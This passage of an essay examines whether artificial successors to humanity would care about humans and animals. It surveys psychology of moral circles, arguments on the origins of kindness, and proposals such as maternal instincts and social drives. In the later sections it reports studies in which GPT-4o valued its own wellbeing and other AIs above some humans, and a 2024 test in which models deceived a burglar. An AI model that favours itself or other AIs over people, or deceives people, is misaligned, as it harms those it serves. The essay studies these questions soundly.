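In their rejoinder, Lavazza and Vilaça largely agree, saying that a "perfect zombie", which carries out orders without consciousness or freedom, would not preserve the value that human beings have. They defend unconscious successors as a means to other ends. The robots could look after what humans left behind and bear witness to the good that humans did. They could also try to make machines conscious, or study and repeat the natural processes that first produced conscious life on Earth. Another possibility is a hybrid, part silicon and part brain organoid (a small, laboratory-grown model of the brain).

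Robots that create conscious beings have to care about them, because those beings will be entirely in their power, whereas robots that only guard a museum don't have to care about anybody. A successor with no moral concern might restart conscious life and then keep the new beings the way people keep laboratory mice. So the more the proposal relies on creating new minds, the more it matters whether robots that behave well without moral motives would also treat those minds well. Lavazza and Vilaça leave open which ethics the builders should give the robots.

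Erler thinks the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious. If individual people could also survive as those machines, he would call the extinction of the species "benign". But conscious successors could suffer, which raises the question of whether making them for this purpose would wrong them, as Bradley and Saad asked about Emma.

### Copies of whole people

An emulation would avoid the problem of choosing traits, because the engineer would copy everything, including Anna's memories. Unlike the machine that merely adopted her preferences, an emulated Anna would remember her daughter's birth, so "my daughter" would still refer to the same girl.

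Brain emulation involves choosing people rather than traits, since somebody has to decide whose brain to scan. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) uses economics and other sciences to predict what a world of emulations, or "ems", would be like. He assumes that ems are cheap to copy and compete for jobs. He argues that by the time companies have scanned about 1,000 people, competition will push nearly all wages down towards the cost of running the hardware. He expects most of the wages to go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one original human.

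A thousand people is about one in eight million of those alive today. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a book review in Reason, each of them might have billions or trillions of copies. Copying one brilliant but cruel logistics manager could produce a billion managers who are also cruel.

Hanson expects productive ems to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted, calm, religious and married, and to work perhaps twelve hours a day. He thinks productivity peaks late, so most would be mentally fifty or older, and their age would bring more trust and less lying and crime. Employers would pick them for being good at their jobs, so any concern for outsiders would arise by chance or because it happened to accompany productivity.

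A reviewer on Econlib (2016), an economics website, thought that Hanson had not followed his own logic far enough. If a tiny hand-picked group supplies all the copies, the reviewer argued, employers could pick the most robot-like humans, humble workaholics who will serve them without complaint. Another Econlib post argued that employers could choose docile people, test a few dozen copies with life-or-death incentives, and treat the rest as slaves. Hanson accepts that em slavery is possible but thinks wages would be too low for owning slaves to bring much profit. That removes one reason to own ems, but employers would still want obedient ones. If they got them, what happened to everyone else would depend mostly on the employers' own moral circle, as it does with an intent-aligned AI.

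Hanson also predicts that ems would trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins. Emulated Anna might therefore start to spend her family's 15 units on other Annas. He expects that humans would be unable to earn wages but might live like today's retirees, whom people rarely kill or rob. He thinks ems would be grateful to humans but would not respect them. This gratitude may protect the generation that built the ems, but it is less clear why it would cover people born later, or animals.

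### Whether kind people have wide moral circles

Lavazza and Vilaça's algorithm and Hanson's employers would both select some pleasant traits. Psychologists have partly measured whether people with these traits also have a wide moral circle.

Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, developed the Moral Expansiveness Scale, a questionnaire that lists 30 entities, including a spouse, a terrorist, a chicken and a coral reef. Respondents place each entity in one of four zones. Entities in the inner circle, which the respondent feels personally responsible for, score 3 points each. Those in the outer circle score 2, those on the fringes of moral concern score 1, and those outside the boundary score 0. The total ranges from 0 to 90.

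In their first study, 117 Americans scored 44 on average. Family and friends got almost the full 3 points each. Fellow citizens, neighbours and co-workers got about 2.1, while foreigners, political opponents and people of other religions averaged 1.5. Chimpanzees, dolphins and cows averaged 1.3, chickens, fish and bees 0.9, and murderers and other villains 0.4. In *Moral expansiveness short form* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018), 518 more Americans answered either the full scale or a ten-item version, and the order was almost the same.

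If a successor had a typical human moral circle with itself at the centre, it would give its own kind scores of 3 and 2. It would probably give humans no more than the 1.5 that people give foreigners, and it might give them only the score people give cows. The fringes of the scale are for beings that deserve minimal concern and to whom the respondent has no moral obligation.

Crimston and colleagues also compared the scale with other measures in two larger groups of Americans. The table gives the correlations. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

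| Measure | 119 people | 289 people |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism values, such as equality and protecting the environment | .36 | .38 |
| Identification with all humanity | – | .39 |
| Empathic concern | – | .24 |
| Perspective taking | – | .22 |
| Caring about being a moral person | .12 | .26 |
| Emphasis on loyalty to the group | −.31 | −.10 |
| Emphasis on respect for authority | −.27 | −.22 |

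The correlation of .12 is small enough to be chance, and the −.10 may be too. Empathic concern is close to what people hope for from an agreeable machine, but its correlation of .24 is weak. If an engineer picked someone from the more empathic half of the 289 people, that person would have about a 58% chance of also being in the half with the wider moral circles, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. A random pick would have a 50% chance. Someone two standard deviations above average in empathy would, on average, score only about 6 points higher out of 90 for the width of their moral circle, enough to move two entities from outside the boundary to the inner circle.

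Values predicted scores on the scale better than traits did, though this may be partly because the universalism questions and the scale both cover nature. The 289 people also imagined a dictator who would spare a threatened group if one volunteer died in its place, and said how many members would have to be at risk before they volunteered. Empathic concern, a trait, correlated with willingness to die for the people of Africa (.33), less with willingness to die for chimpanzees (.17), and hardly at all with willingness to die for coral reefs (.05). Universalism, a value, correlated more with willingness to die for chimpanzees (.24) and reefs (.21) than for Africans (.14). Machines given only a warm personality might therefore be good to people but do little for other creatures.

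Believing that others can feel may also contribute to moral concern. In a group of 91 people, those who attributed more fear and pain to the entities on the list also tended to have wider moral circles (a correlation of .30). A successor's concern might then depend on which beings it believes are conscious. If it decided that only silicon-based beings can suffer, it would leave out humans and other animals.

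Hanson's predictions fit badly with the last two rows of the table. He expects poor, hard-working ems to return to the values of farming societies, which emphasise honour, order, hierarchy and religion and put less weight on sharing. People who stress authority tend to have somewhat narrower moral circles. The evidence on conservatism in general is less clear. In the 2018 study, conservatism was associated with a narrower circle on the full scale, but not on the short one, which leaves out politically divisive entries such as refugees and terrorists. Religious people scored about the same as everyone else on both scales.

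Age may matter too. In *Older adults across the globe exhibit increased prosocial behavior*, older people helped others more but also favoured their own group more. If that held for ems who were mentally fifty or older, they might be generous with one another but leave little for outsiders. *The Age of Em* also predicts that the big clans will discriminate against less common ones.

Some people combine generosity with a wide circle of moral concern. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, two groups of altruists scored higher on moral expansiveness than a comparison group, and people with higher scores were more willing to endorse helping strangers and distant people. An engineer choosing people to model successors on might do better to start with altruists like these than with the most productive workers.

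An engineer might also favor honesty-humility, which some psychologists add to the usual five personality traits. People who score high on it are sincere, fair and not greedy. A successor with this trait would probably take less from those it dealt with, but it could still sincerely believe that animals don't matter morally.

These correlations describe how traits go together in people, who have similar brains and usually similar childhoods. A machine could have one trait without the others, so raising its empathy score might not widen its moral circle even by the few points expected in a human. The circle also depends on the culture that supplies the data. In *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, Chinese respondents' ratings of foreigners, homosexual people and people of other religions clustered at the fringes of moral concern, while their ratings of soldiers, neighbours and charity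 workers clustered in the outer circle.

### Concern when there is something to gain

A successor would have power over everyone else, and most of the people who filled in these questionnaires gave up nothing by being generous. Crimston and colleagues suspect that moral circles widen once people's basic needs are met and shrink when they are not. They cite research in which people became more willing to see outsiders as exploitable when resources were scarce, and an experiment in which meat-eaters gave a cow less moral value when they were about to eat beef.

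The only difference was that the volunteers were about to benefit from a low opinion of the cow. A successor could likewise benefit from a low opinion of any being whose land or energy it could use. This supports Lavazza and Vilaça's worry about scarcity, but it also suggests that plenty might not fully solve the problem, since the meat-eaters were not starving.

Hanson expects ems to behave like people who get and keep power today, flattering their bosses more, criticising them less and asking more directly for what they want. A person with a wide moral circle might be worse at this, because caring about outsiders often means telling the boss something unwelcome.

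Crimston and colleagues did test whether people would make one small sacrifice. They invited 89 psychology students in Australia to write in support of legal personhood for Tommy, a captive chimpanzee, and warned them that success could disrupt livestock farming. Students with wider moral circles were more likely to write (.29), and each extra point on the scale was associated with about 6% higher odds of writing. Empathic concern did not predict who would write after the researchers controlled for the other measures. The students earned no extra course credit for writing, but it took only a few minutes, and none had to give up meat.

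## The sources of human concern for others, and whether a built mind could have them

The students who wrote letters for a captive chimpanzee got nothing in return, and many people do similar things. If their concern came from causes that no machine shares, there is less reason to expect it in an artificial successor.

### The argument from origins

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have argued along these lines for years. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

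1. Humans care about others because of particular causes in their past. They lived among relatives, traded favours, understood other people by imagining being them, and took in moral ideas from their culture.
2. A machine that engineers build does not have these causes behind it.
3. Intelligence alone does not make a mind care about anyone.
4. So a machine will not care about anyone unless somebody finds a way to make it care.

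Even if a machine's history lacks the causes that gave humans concern for others, it does not quite follow that the machine would lack that concern. The argument also has to assume that nothing else in the machine's history would have the same effect, and much of the dispute is about this assumption.

Kinship is probably the oldest source of human concern for others. Relatives carry many of the same genes, so a gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread. Full sisters share about half of the genes that vary between people, so helping a sister benefits the helper's genes when the sister gains more than twice what the helper loses. If a woman gives her starving sister a meal that is worth three times as much to the sister as to her, her genes gain the equivalent of half a meal overall.

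*Human Values Are Contingent*, a web supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines aliens that were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. Such aliens might care about each individual in exact proportion to how closely they are related, 50% for one and 12.5% for another, and feel nothing for a stranger. Human ancestors could not calculate relatedness this way, and their feelings for friends, lovers and family merged into a general goodwill that can extend to strangers.

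People also gain by trading favours. Suppose a person would lose 1 unit by helping a stranger and gain 20 from a lasting friendship. Helping is worthwhile if the chance of meeting again is above 5%, and people can seldom be sure it is lower. Evolutionary psychologists simulated agents who met and either cooperated or cheated, and found that it made more sense to bet on meeting again, and so to cooperate.

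In an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks what would make an animal good at winning allies. It could have a specific urge to feed them, as vampire bats do when they share blood. But an animal that smiles when its friends smile and winces when they wince will do them favours of every kind, and will avoid angering them in new situations. Machines might have other ways of winning trust. *Niceness is unnatural* lists a reputation for honesty, a mind that others can read, and merging with an ally. People cannot show a business partner their thoughts to prove that they mean to pay, but a machine might be able to do something similar.

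Imagining being other people in order to understand them may be the most important source of human concern for others. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that human ancestors needed to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Because human brains work much alike, people could make these predictions by pretending to be the other person. The pretending also affects the pretender's own feelings, which is why people wince when they see someone else drop a rock on their toe. An AI has no toes or pain signals and has to learn about people from the outside, so it could learn to predict that the person will yelp without having any reason to wince.

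*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* gives a similar account, and adds that this kind of empathy is on by default for anything we model as similar to ourselves. People can switch it off for enemies, foreigners and sometimes strangers.

The last cause is culture. Yudkowsky and Soares think that Christian universalism, the belief that all people are equal before God, played a part in ending most slavery. They would like to believe that humans would have ended it anyway, but they doubt it, and they point out that nobody has seen whether a society can stay universalist for a century or two without a universalist religion. Their history is plausible but incomplete, because many slaveholders were also Christians and quoted scripture in their defence. Christianity alone was not enough to end slavery. If several things had to come together, human concern looks more fragile, as they say, unless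 some other combination would have worked as well.

### Whether kindness needed the human causes

Paul Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's list of causes does not show that kindness is rare. He counted about ten items on it, including the need to trade favours, the use of empathy to model others, and humans not being clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship. He took Yudkowsky to mean that perhaps 5% of alien species, and almost no machines, would be kind.

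He replies that nobody has shown these causes to be unusually good at producing kindness. Each seems to push people towards it separately, and if ten accidents of human history all made humans a little kinder, another species or an AI would probably have accidents of its own. He also argues that when many independent influences add up to an outcome, the high and low ones tend to cancel out, so a long list of causes suggests that humans are fairly ordinary in their kindness.

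Suppose there are ten possible causes of kindness, and a mind has an independent, even chance of having each one. If any single cause is enough to produce some kindness, all but one in 1,024 minds will have it, but if all ten are needed, only one in 1,024 will. So Christiano and Yudkowsky can agree on every cause in the list and still disagree almost completely about whether machines would be kind, because they may disagree about whether one cause is enough or several are needed together.

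The human evidence fits Christiano's picture better, at least for weak forms of concern. People raised without any universalist religion love their friends, and people are kind to dogs, which are not their kin and cannot return most favours. But all this evidence comes from humans, so we cannot infer from it what would happen in a mind that also lacked the human kind of brain.

Christiano also suggests that AI systems might be kind because developers train them in settings where being kind to humans is a very good strategy, and train them to imitate people, many of whom are kind. He accepts that arguments about origins could lower the chance of kindness to 50% or somewhat less, but says a figure near zero "seems like a joke". By kindness he means only some small weight on respecting the wishes of weak beings that already exist. Whether that would be enough to protect anyone is a separate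 question.

*Niceness is unnatural* adds that even minds that take on some of their partners' goals can do so in many ways. They can differ in how many of those goals they adopt, how long their patience lasts, which kinds of cheating they notice and how they guard against fakers. Humans have a particular combination of these traits. A machine with a different combination might take the side of anyone who asks politely, or drop a partner for good after one late payment. It would have something like kindness, but people might not welcome it.

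Christiano found one argument on the other side compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while humans were still fairly dumb, and stopped before they became clever enough to work out when kindness did not benefit them. If it had kept going, it might have removed the kindness. Engineers, by contrast, keep training AI systems as the systems get smarter. Christiano thinks this matters only if kindness is a disadvantage in training. Whether it is depends on what developers reward. Someone who trains an AI to negotiate rents for landlords, and scores it on the rent, is probably penalising kindness to tenants.

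### Acquired preferences and inherent values

A machine without a human past would also lack the causes of human cruelty. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes this case for current AI. It argues that selfishness and the urge to dominate evolved through natural selection, as organisms competed for food and mates. Developers and users select AI systems for usefulness, so the paper expects them to be submissive and even to flatter people too much, which is also dangerous.

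The paper separates inherent values from acquired preferences. An animal's dislike of bitterness is an inherent value, which evolved because animals that ate bitter berries tended to die of poison. A language model completes "Killing innocent people is" with "morally wrong" because the people who wrote its training text would have. That is an acquired preference, and according to the paper, such a preference lacks the network of bodily mechanisms that keeps an animal's values working without prompting.

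The distinction is useful, but it is a weaker guide to behaviour than it seems. A man who learned from his grandmother not to kick dogs may keep that acquired preference all his life. The paper's argument that acquired preferences are weaker in machines is theoretical. Testing it would require running a system for a long time with little instruction and seeing whether its preferences lasted.

A system can also do damage without an urge to dominate. If its owner tells it to keep a mine profitable, it may recommend moving the village next door. The paper responds that a 500-word reply drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10^2000 forms, so no machine can search them all for the one that best serves a goal. A language model, the paper argues, takes only steps that look plausible in light of what people have written, so it would never propose feeding humans into a paperclip factory.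 On this view, intelligence and values cannot be separated in such a system, because its values determine which options it considers.

This is a decent argument against the paperclip story. But a working mind needs only some sense of what is relevant, which need not include concern for others. An expert poacher knows exactly which tracks and patrols matter without needing to care about the animals. Choosing plausible steps doesn't protect everyone either. If someone asks for a cheap way to produce eggs, battery cages are among the most plausible answers.

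The paper's reassurance also does not extend to artificial successors that outlast their users. On its account, all of an AI's goals come from its users, so the AI has not taken over any decisions. Once its users were gone, it would have to stop, keep following their last instructions, or have acquired goals in some way the paper does not describe.

### Whether intelligence would discover morality

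Some people think intelligence alone produces concern for others. They expect a sufficiently intelligent mind to work out that suffering is bad, much as it would work out that there is no largest prime number, and to act on that conclusion.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so an intelligent machine need not care about others. David Hume held a similar view in the eighteenth century. In *Morality as Natural History*, Curry summarises Hume's view as saying that passion sets the goals of action, reason works out how to achieve them, and sympathy is one of the passions. Someone with perfect reasoning and no sympathy would then be very good at getting whatever else they wanted. Caplan (2016), an economist arguing with Yudkowsky, quotes Yudkowsky's version of the thesis, which adds that AIs are not automatically nice and that moral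 internalism is false. Moral internalism is the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the rest too full of jargon to say whether he agreed.

The idea that intelligence would discover morality assumes both that there are moral truths an intelligent mind can find and that finding them would motivate it. People who focus on the first assumption tend to overlook the second. A village landlord could understand what life is like for the lowest caste, and explain well why caste is unjust, yet still want the same things as before. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* reports that recent chatbots resolve moral dilemmas at about the highest of Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Those stages grade the reasons people give, so a high score is better evidence of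 understanding than of concern.

Conscious minds may have a better route to morality. A being that has suffered knows from experience that suffering is worth avoiding, and it can see that others avoid it too. But wanting its own pain to stop does not logically require it to want others' pain to stop, and torturers use pain because they know it is unpleasant.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how common they are. Even if a brilliant mind could care only about paperclips, the methods people actually use to build such minds might nearly always produce ones that care about people. If the thesis is true, concern for others can't be counted on to appear automatically, but that is no reason to think it unlikely.

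In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) tried to list the principles a sentient superintelligence might hold and gave each a confidence level. He had low confidence that greater sentience brings stronger morality, noting that power corrupts and that an AI might become powerful without becoming more conscious. He also had low confidence that machines would give special treatment to their makers. He had high confidence that a sentient superintelligence would put its own needs above human needs.

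Van Belle is more hopeful about a principle he calls "recurprocity". A superintelligence that expects to be replaced by something greater might treat humans well, in the hope that its own successor will treat it the same way. But this helps humans only if the successor would know how the superintelligence had behaved and care about it. The motive is also selfish, so it would not count as moral concern as defined here. Van Belle says that no empirical evidence supports his list.

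In her Aeon essay *Raising Good Robots* (2017), the philosopher Regina Rini contrasts a "celestial" view, on which moral truths hold whatever humans are like, with an "organic" view, on which morality grew out of the nature of creatures like us. She considers robots that care about sofas as well as people. On the celestial view, the robots may have discovered something about sofas that humans missed, or they may have made a mistake. On the organic view, it is harder to say what the mistake would be, because their morality grew out of their nature as ours did out of ours.

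A robot that cared a little about sofas would be harmless, but such robots could do harm if they had the deciding vote on whether a town heated its hospital or its furniture warehouse. Rini compares making moral robots to raising children, who learn their parents' morality and then sometimes disagree with it. Parents can usually accept this disagreement because their children are much like them, and even a child who rejects everything her parents taught her doesn't start caring about sofas.

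### Installing maternal instincts

Engineers who want a machine to care about others do not need to repeat the history that made humans care, just as the Wright brothers studied birds but did not have to evolve wings. Several researchers have therefore proposed copying one of the sources of human concern into a machine.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed in August 2025 that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. He reasoned that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. Her instincts and social pressure make her get up when the baby cries. An AI with such instincts would not want to remove them, he argued, because it would not want its children to die.

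A mother's care for her child shows that a stronger mind can serve a weaker one for years at great sacrifice to itself. But Hinton admitted that he did not know how to build such care into a machine. Maternal care depends on things a machine lacks, including pregnancy, hormones and a long history of genetic selection.

A mother's preference is also for her own young, and mothers of many species ignore or attack the young of others. Developers would have to make the AI keep regarding humans as its children even after it had built new machines. Adults may not want such a relationship, because although a baby controls when its mother wakes up, she decides what it eats and where it lives. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton for a related reason, saying that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency.

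### Installing care for sentient life

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested building an AI that cares about sentient life in general. He thought this might be easier than building one that cares only about humans, because the AI would be sentient itself. He pointed to human empathy for animals, and suspected that it arises because people model others with the same circuits they use to model themselves, since that is the most efficient way to do it.

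This would include the hens, and it would avoid the problem that "our kind" changes meaning when a machine says it. Patel objected that most sentient beings may eventually be AIs. If eight billion humans shared the world with a trillion sentient machines, and the AI gave every being equal weight, humans would make up less than 1% of those it cared about. That share would shrink as companies made more sentient machines. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best one.

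The mechanism strengthens the objection. If empathy comes from using a model of oneself to understand others, it will be strongest for those most like oneself, which for an AI means other AIs. Just as a human winces when someone else stubs a toe, a machine might wince at another machine's corrupted memory file and feel little about the toe. Its care for sentient life would then favour machines, even before considering how many machines and other sentient beings there were.

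Sutskever's account also assumes that shared circuits produce lasting empathy. Millidge (2023) developed a version of this idea in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*. A brain has to guess how rewarding a new situation will be, so it learns a reward model from past experience. If it stores information efficiently, its code for "I am hurt" will be similar to its code for "she is hurt". The reward model will then react to her injury too, so empathy will arise without having to evolve separately.

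A comment on Millidge's essay gives a reason this reaction might not last. Suppose a brain predicts 10 units of reward when it is about to eat chocolate and, because the situations look alike, 2 units when Joe is about to. When Joe eats his chocolate, the brain gets no reward. If it corrects a tenth of its error each time, its prediction falls to 1.8, then 1.62, and after twenty of Joe's chocolates it is about 0.24. Learning would gradually remove the empathy in this way, but adults still have it, so something else must be maintaining it.

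The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the same case in *Against empathy-by-default*. His example is that people hold different opinions about tofu and feta, even though both are similar-looking white blocks, because brains easily learn to tell similar things apart when it matters. Territorial animals also fit this view, since they model their rivals without showing them much sympathy.

### Training a model to represent itself and others alike

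Engineers could also impose an overlap between how a model responds to its own situation and how it responds to other people's. Neuroscientists have found more of this overlap in the brains of altruistic people, and less in people with psychopathic traits when they see someone in pain. Some researchers have therefore trained AI models so that their internal activity differs less between prompts about the model itself and similar prompts about someone else.

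In one set of tests in 2024, language models had to recommend one of two rooms to a burglar, one holding a cheap object and the other an expensive one. The smallest of three models deceived the burglar about 74% of the time before the training and about 17% afterwards. The two larger models deceived him every time before the training and in fewer than 10% of cases afterwards.

The result shows that developers can reduce one kind of deception by changing a model's internal workings, without rewarding any particular answer. This is useful because a model that learns only to produce approved answers might be pretending. But the result is weak evidence of concern for others. The trained model is more honest with a burglar, which could harm the owner of the expensive object, and the result doesn't show whether the model would give anything up for someone else.

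Critics of the method expect a capable AI to notice that it is not other people, however much its internal states overlap, and to decide for itself whether to act on the resemblance. The chocolate problem would also return in any system that kept learning from its own rewards. Complete overlap would be a problem even if it lasted, because a machine that could not tell Anna's hunger from its own might respond by recharging its batteries. To help her, it has to know that she wants lunch and it doesn't, and still be motivated to help her get it.

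### Building social instincts into the reward function

Byrnes thinks that human sympathy survives because evolution built it into the brain's reward function, which produces the signals the rest of the brain learns from. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he uses spiders to explain how this could work. A person's genes can build a circuit that sends a bad signal when a large spider is in view, but not one that detects a spider behind the sofa. If only the sight of a spider set off the signal, people would learn to close their eyes. So the brain has to learn which thoughts resemble seeing a spider and let them set off the signal too. In the same way, the thought of a distant friend in pain can produce a real bad signal, and the brain does not learn to ignore the thought as a false prediction.

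He proposes that a single circuit, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, produces four kinds of reward. Which kind a person gets depends on whether they see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about them.

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: I want them happy | Approval: I want them to like and admire me |
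| Enemy | Schadenfreude: I want them to suffer | Provocation: I want to pick a fight |

In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes describes two rough plans for making a future AI safe. Engineers could shape its particular desires, for instance so that it wants to follow the law, or they could work out how human social instincts operate and put them, or something inspired by them, into its reward function. He has in mind machines that learn much as brains do, which nobody has yet built. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he argues for starting from humans because, if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too, and if humans can't, everyone is in trouble anyway. He calls the question of what code would produce such machines "an unsolved problem", and the circuit he proposes is itself a hypothesis.

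This resembles Moravec's module, with its trouble signal for other people's distress, and Byrnes's analysis shows how such a signal could go wrong. A signal that makes other people's suffering unpleasant gives a mind a reason to relieve it, but also a reason not to notice it. People look away, or come to see the sufferer as unimportant, as an enemy, as less than a person, or as actually fine. The meat-eaters who thought less of a cow just before eating beef did something similar. A robot with Moravec's module could quiet the signal by simulating fewer people.

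Sympathy can also cause problems even when it works. It gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, or to treat others as they would want to be treated themselves, regardless of what the others want. People can exploit it by pretending to be upset. People can also sympathize with things that feel nothing, such as teddy bears, so a machine with human-like sympathy might care about objects such as sofas.

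Byrnes thinks that humans mostly avoid the worst of this because of the approval reward. People keep looking at a suffering friend partly because they like to imagine others seeing them as compassionate, and they leave the drink alone because the friend would be furious. Both reasons depend on caring what certain people think. Engineers would therefore have to make an AI want human approval as well as human happiness, and the approval of tenants and villagers as well as that of the company that built it. The AI would also have to keep seeing humans as friends worth impressing after it became more capable than any of them. Even humans, who have the original circuit, do not reliably keep seeing their own parents this way after surpassing them.

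## What language models have taken over from human text and training

Byrnes's proposals are for machines that nobody has built. Today's AI systems are mostly language models, which developers train in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of which people wrote. In post-training, the developer uses example conversations, ratings and rules to train it to behave like a helpful assistant. Neither stage gives it relatives, friends or a body, so any concern it has for others must come from the text or from the developer.

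Some people think that models trained on human writing will end up with roughly human values unless something goes wrong. They argue that to predict the rest of a widow's letter and a friend's reply, a model has to represent what she has lost and what a decent friend would write. After billions of pages, it has learned a great deal about what people value, and the assistant that post-training makes from it will tend to choose as those people would. Matthew Barnett, for example, has used this argument to defend AI successors.

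The weakest step in the argument is the move from knowing what people value to acting on it. Human writing includes both the village doctor's letters and the landlord's. A model that predicts both accurately can predict what each man would do about a new well, but that does not settle whose choice it will make when given a digger. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) adds that the training text does not represent humanity in general. Reddit, for example, supplies a lot of it, and Reddit's users do not resemble the wider population.

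One way to find out what a model has taken over is to make it choose.

### Choosing between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed these in pairs to 23 language models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary, and asked each model to choose the one it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders so that a bias toward answering "A" would not distort the result.

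They then looked for a set of numbers that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each event *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two events are 1 unit apart and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model will choose the better one 84% of the time. At 2 units apart, it will choose it 98% of the time.

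If a model's choices were arbitrary, no set of scores for the options would fit them well. The fit improved as models got larger. The largest models also had circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to money, money to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot, in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three options. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. Larger models also agreed with each other more, which the researchers suspect is because the models learned from much the same text.

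Up to this point the results suit the argument from pretraining. The specific values suit it less well. To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people saved and fitted a curve for each country:

U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

Because of the logarithm, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much as going from 1 to 10. If *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life counts as much as ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. That is roughly the rate Mazeika and colleagues report for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model also ranked Chinese lives above American ones and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones. Its answer to a direct question might be that it doesn't prefer any country's people.

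The researchers also compared how much GPT-4o valued the wellbeing of particular individuals, measured in years of healthy life. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. If a successor had these values, humans would be in Anna's position after the engineer copies her preferences into a machine.

GPT-4o seems unlikely to have got such weights by averaging what people write, since few people have written that ten Americans are worth one Japanese person. The model may have learned to favour people whom its training text describes as neglected, or post-training may have overcorrected for a Western bias, but we can't tell which from its choices alone.

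### How much the wording matters

The rate of ten to one depends on a format that rules out "no preference", the answer most people would give. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o about the same set of countries, but let it grade its preference on a scale. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model favoured some countries over others, as before. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option in every comparison.

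Khan and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy owes more to the format than to the model's values. That is fair up to a point, but the neutral answer isn't obviously the true one. A hospital administrator may sincerely say that all patients are equal, yet lean towards the one who speaks her language when two patients need the same ventilator. A successor that had to divide scarce things among people would constantly face forced choices, with no neutral option. The experiment does show that GPT-4o's lean was weak enough for a neutral option to hide it completely.

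Trhlik and colleagues repeated part of the study on newer models, and varied the task surrounding the question instead of the answer format. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and cut the list to 50 outcomes covering human lives, money, animals, world events, gains in power for AI, and the model's own survival. Each model made its choices once with no context and once each while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script.

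The broad ranking was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. The order of saving a life, then getting money, then owing money was much the same everywhere. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts, and the shifts were larger for lives, animals and self-preservation than for events like nuclear war. The researchers also compared the ratio between the utilities of every two outcomes across contexts. For a typical pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. These ratios are not the same as Mazeika's rates, which count lives, but they make any single figure for what a life is worth to a model look unreliable.

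Some of the changes affect humans directly. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

Answers that vary with the setting don't show that a model has no values, since people's answers vary too. These models rank a life above money in every setting, as the argument from pretraining predicts. But the weight they give humans relative to AIs, or one group of humans relative to another, changes with the setting, and those weights would decide how a successor treated the people it replaced.

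### A taste for machine writing

A successor might also be partial to machines without ranking them above people. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, asked language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open ones, to choose between two consumer products, academic papers or films. A person had described one item and a language model had described the other. The models tended to pick the item that a model had described, and did so more than human judges.

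That looks like favouritism towards one's own kind, and Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had earlier found that models acting as judges recognise and favour their own output. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of Laurito's data published this October, found no detectable preference among models for their own writing over that of other models. The models appear to share a preference for a certain style.

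This makes loyalty a less likely explanation, because a loyal model should prefer its own writing. But if a model with this preference awarded grants, a fisherman who wrote his own application would still lose money to neighbours who had a chatbot write theirs, whatever the model's attitude to humans, and even if it had none. He could avoid the loss by using the chatbot too, which would not help if the model were prejudiced against fishermen.

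### What models say about animals, and what they pay

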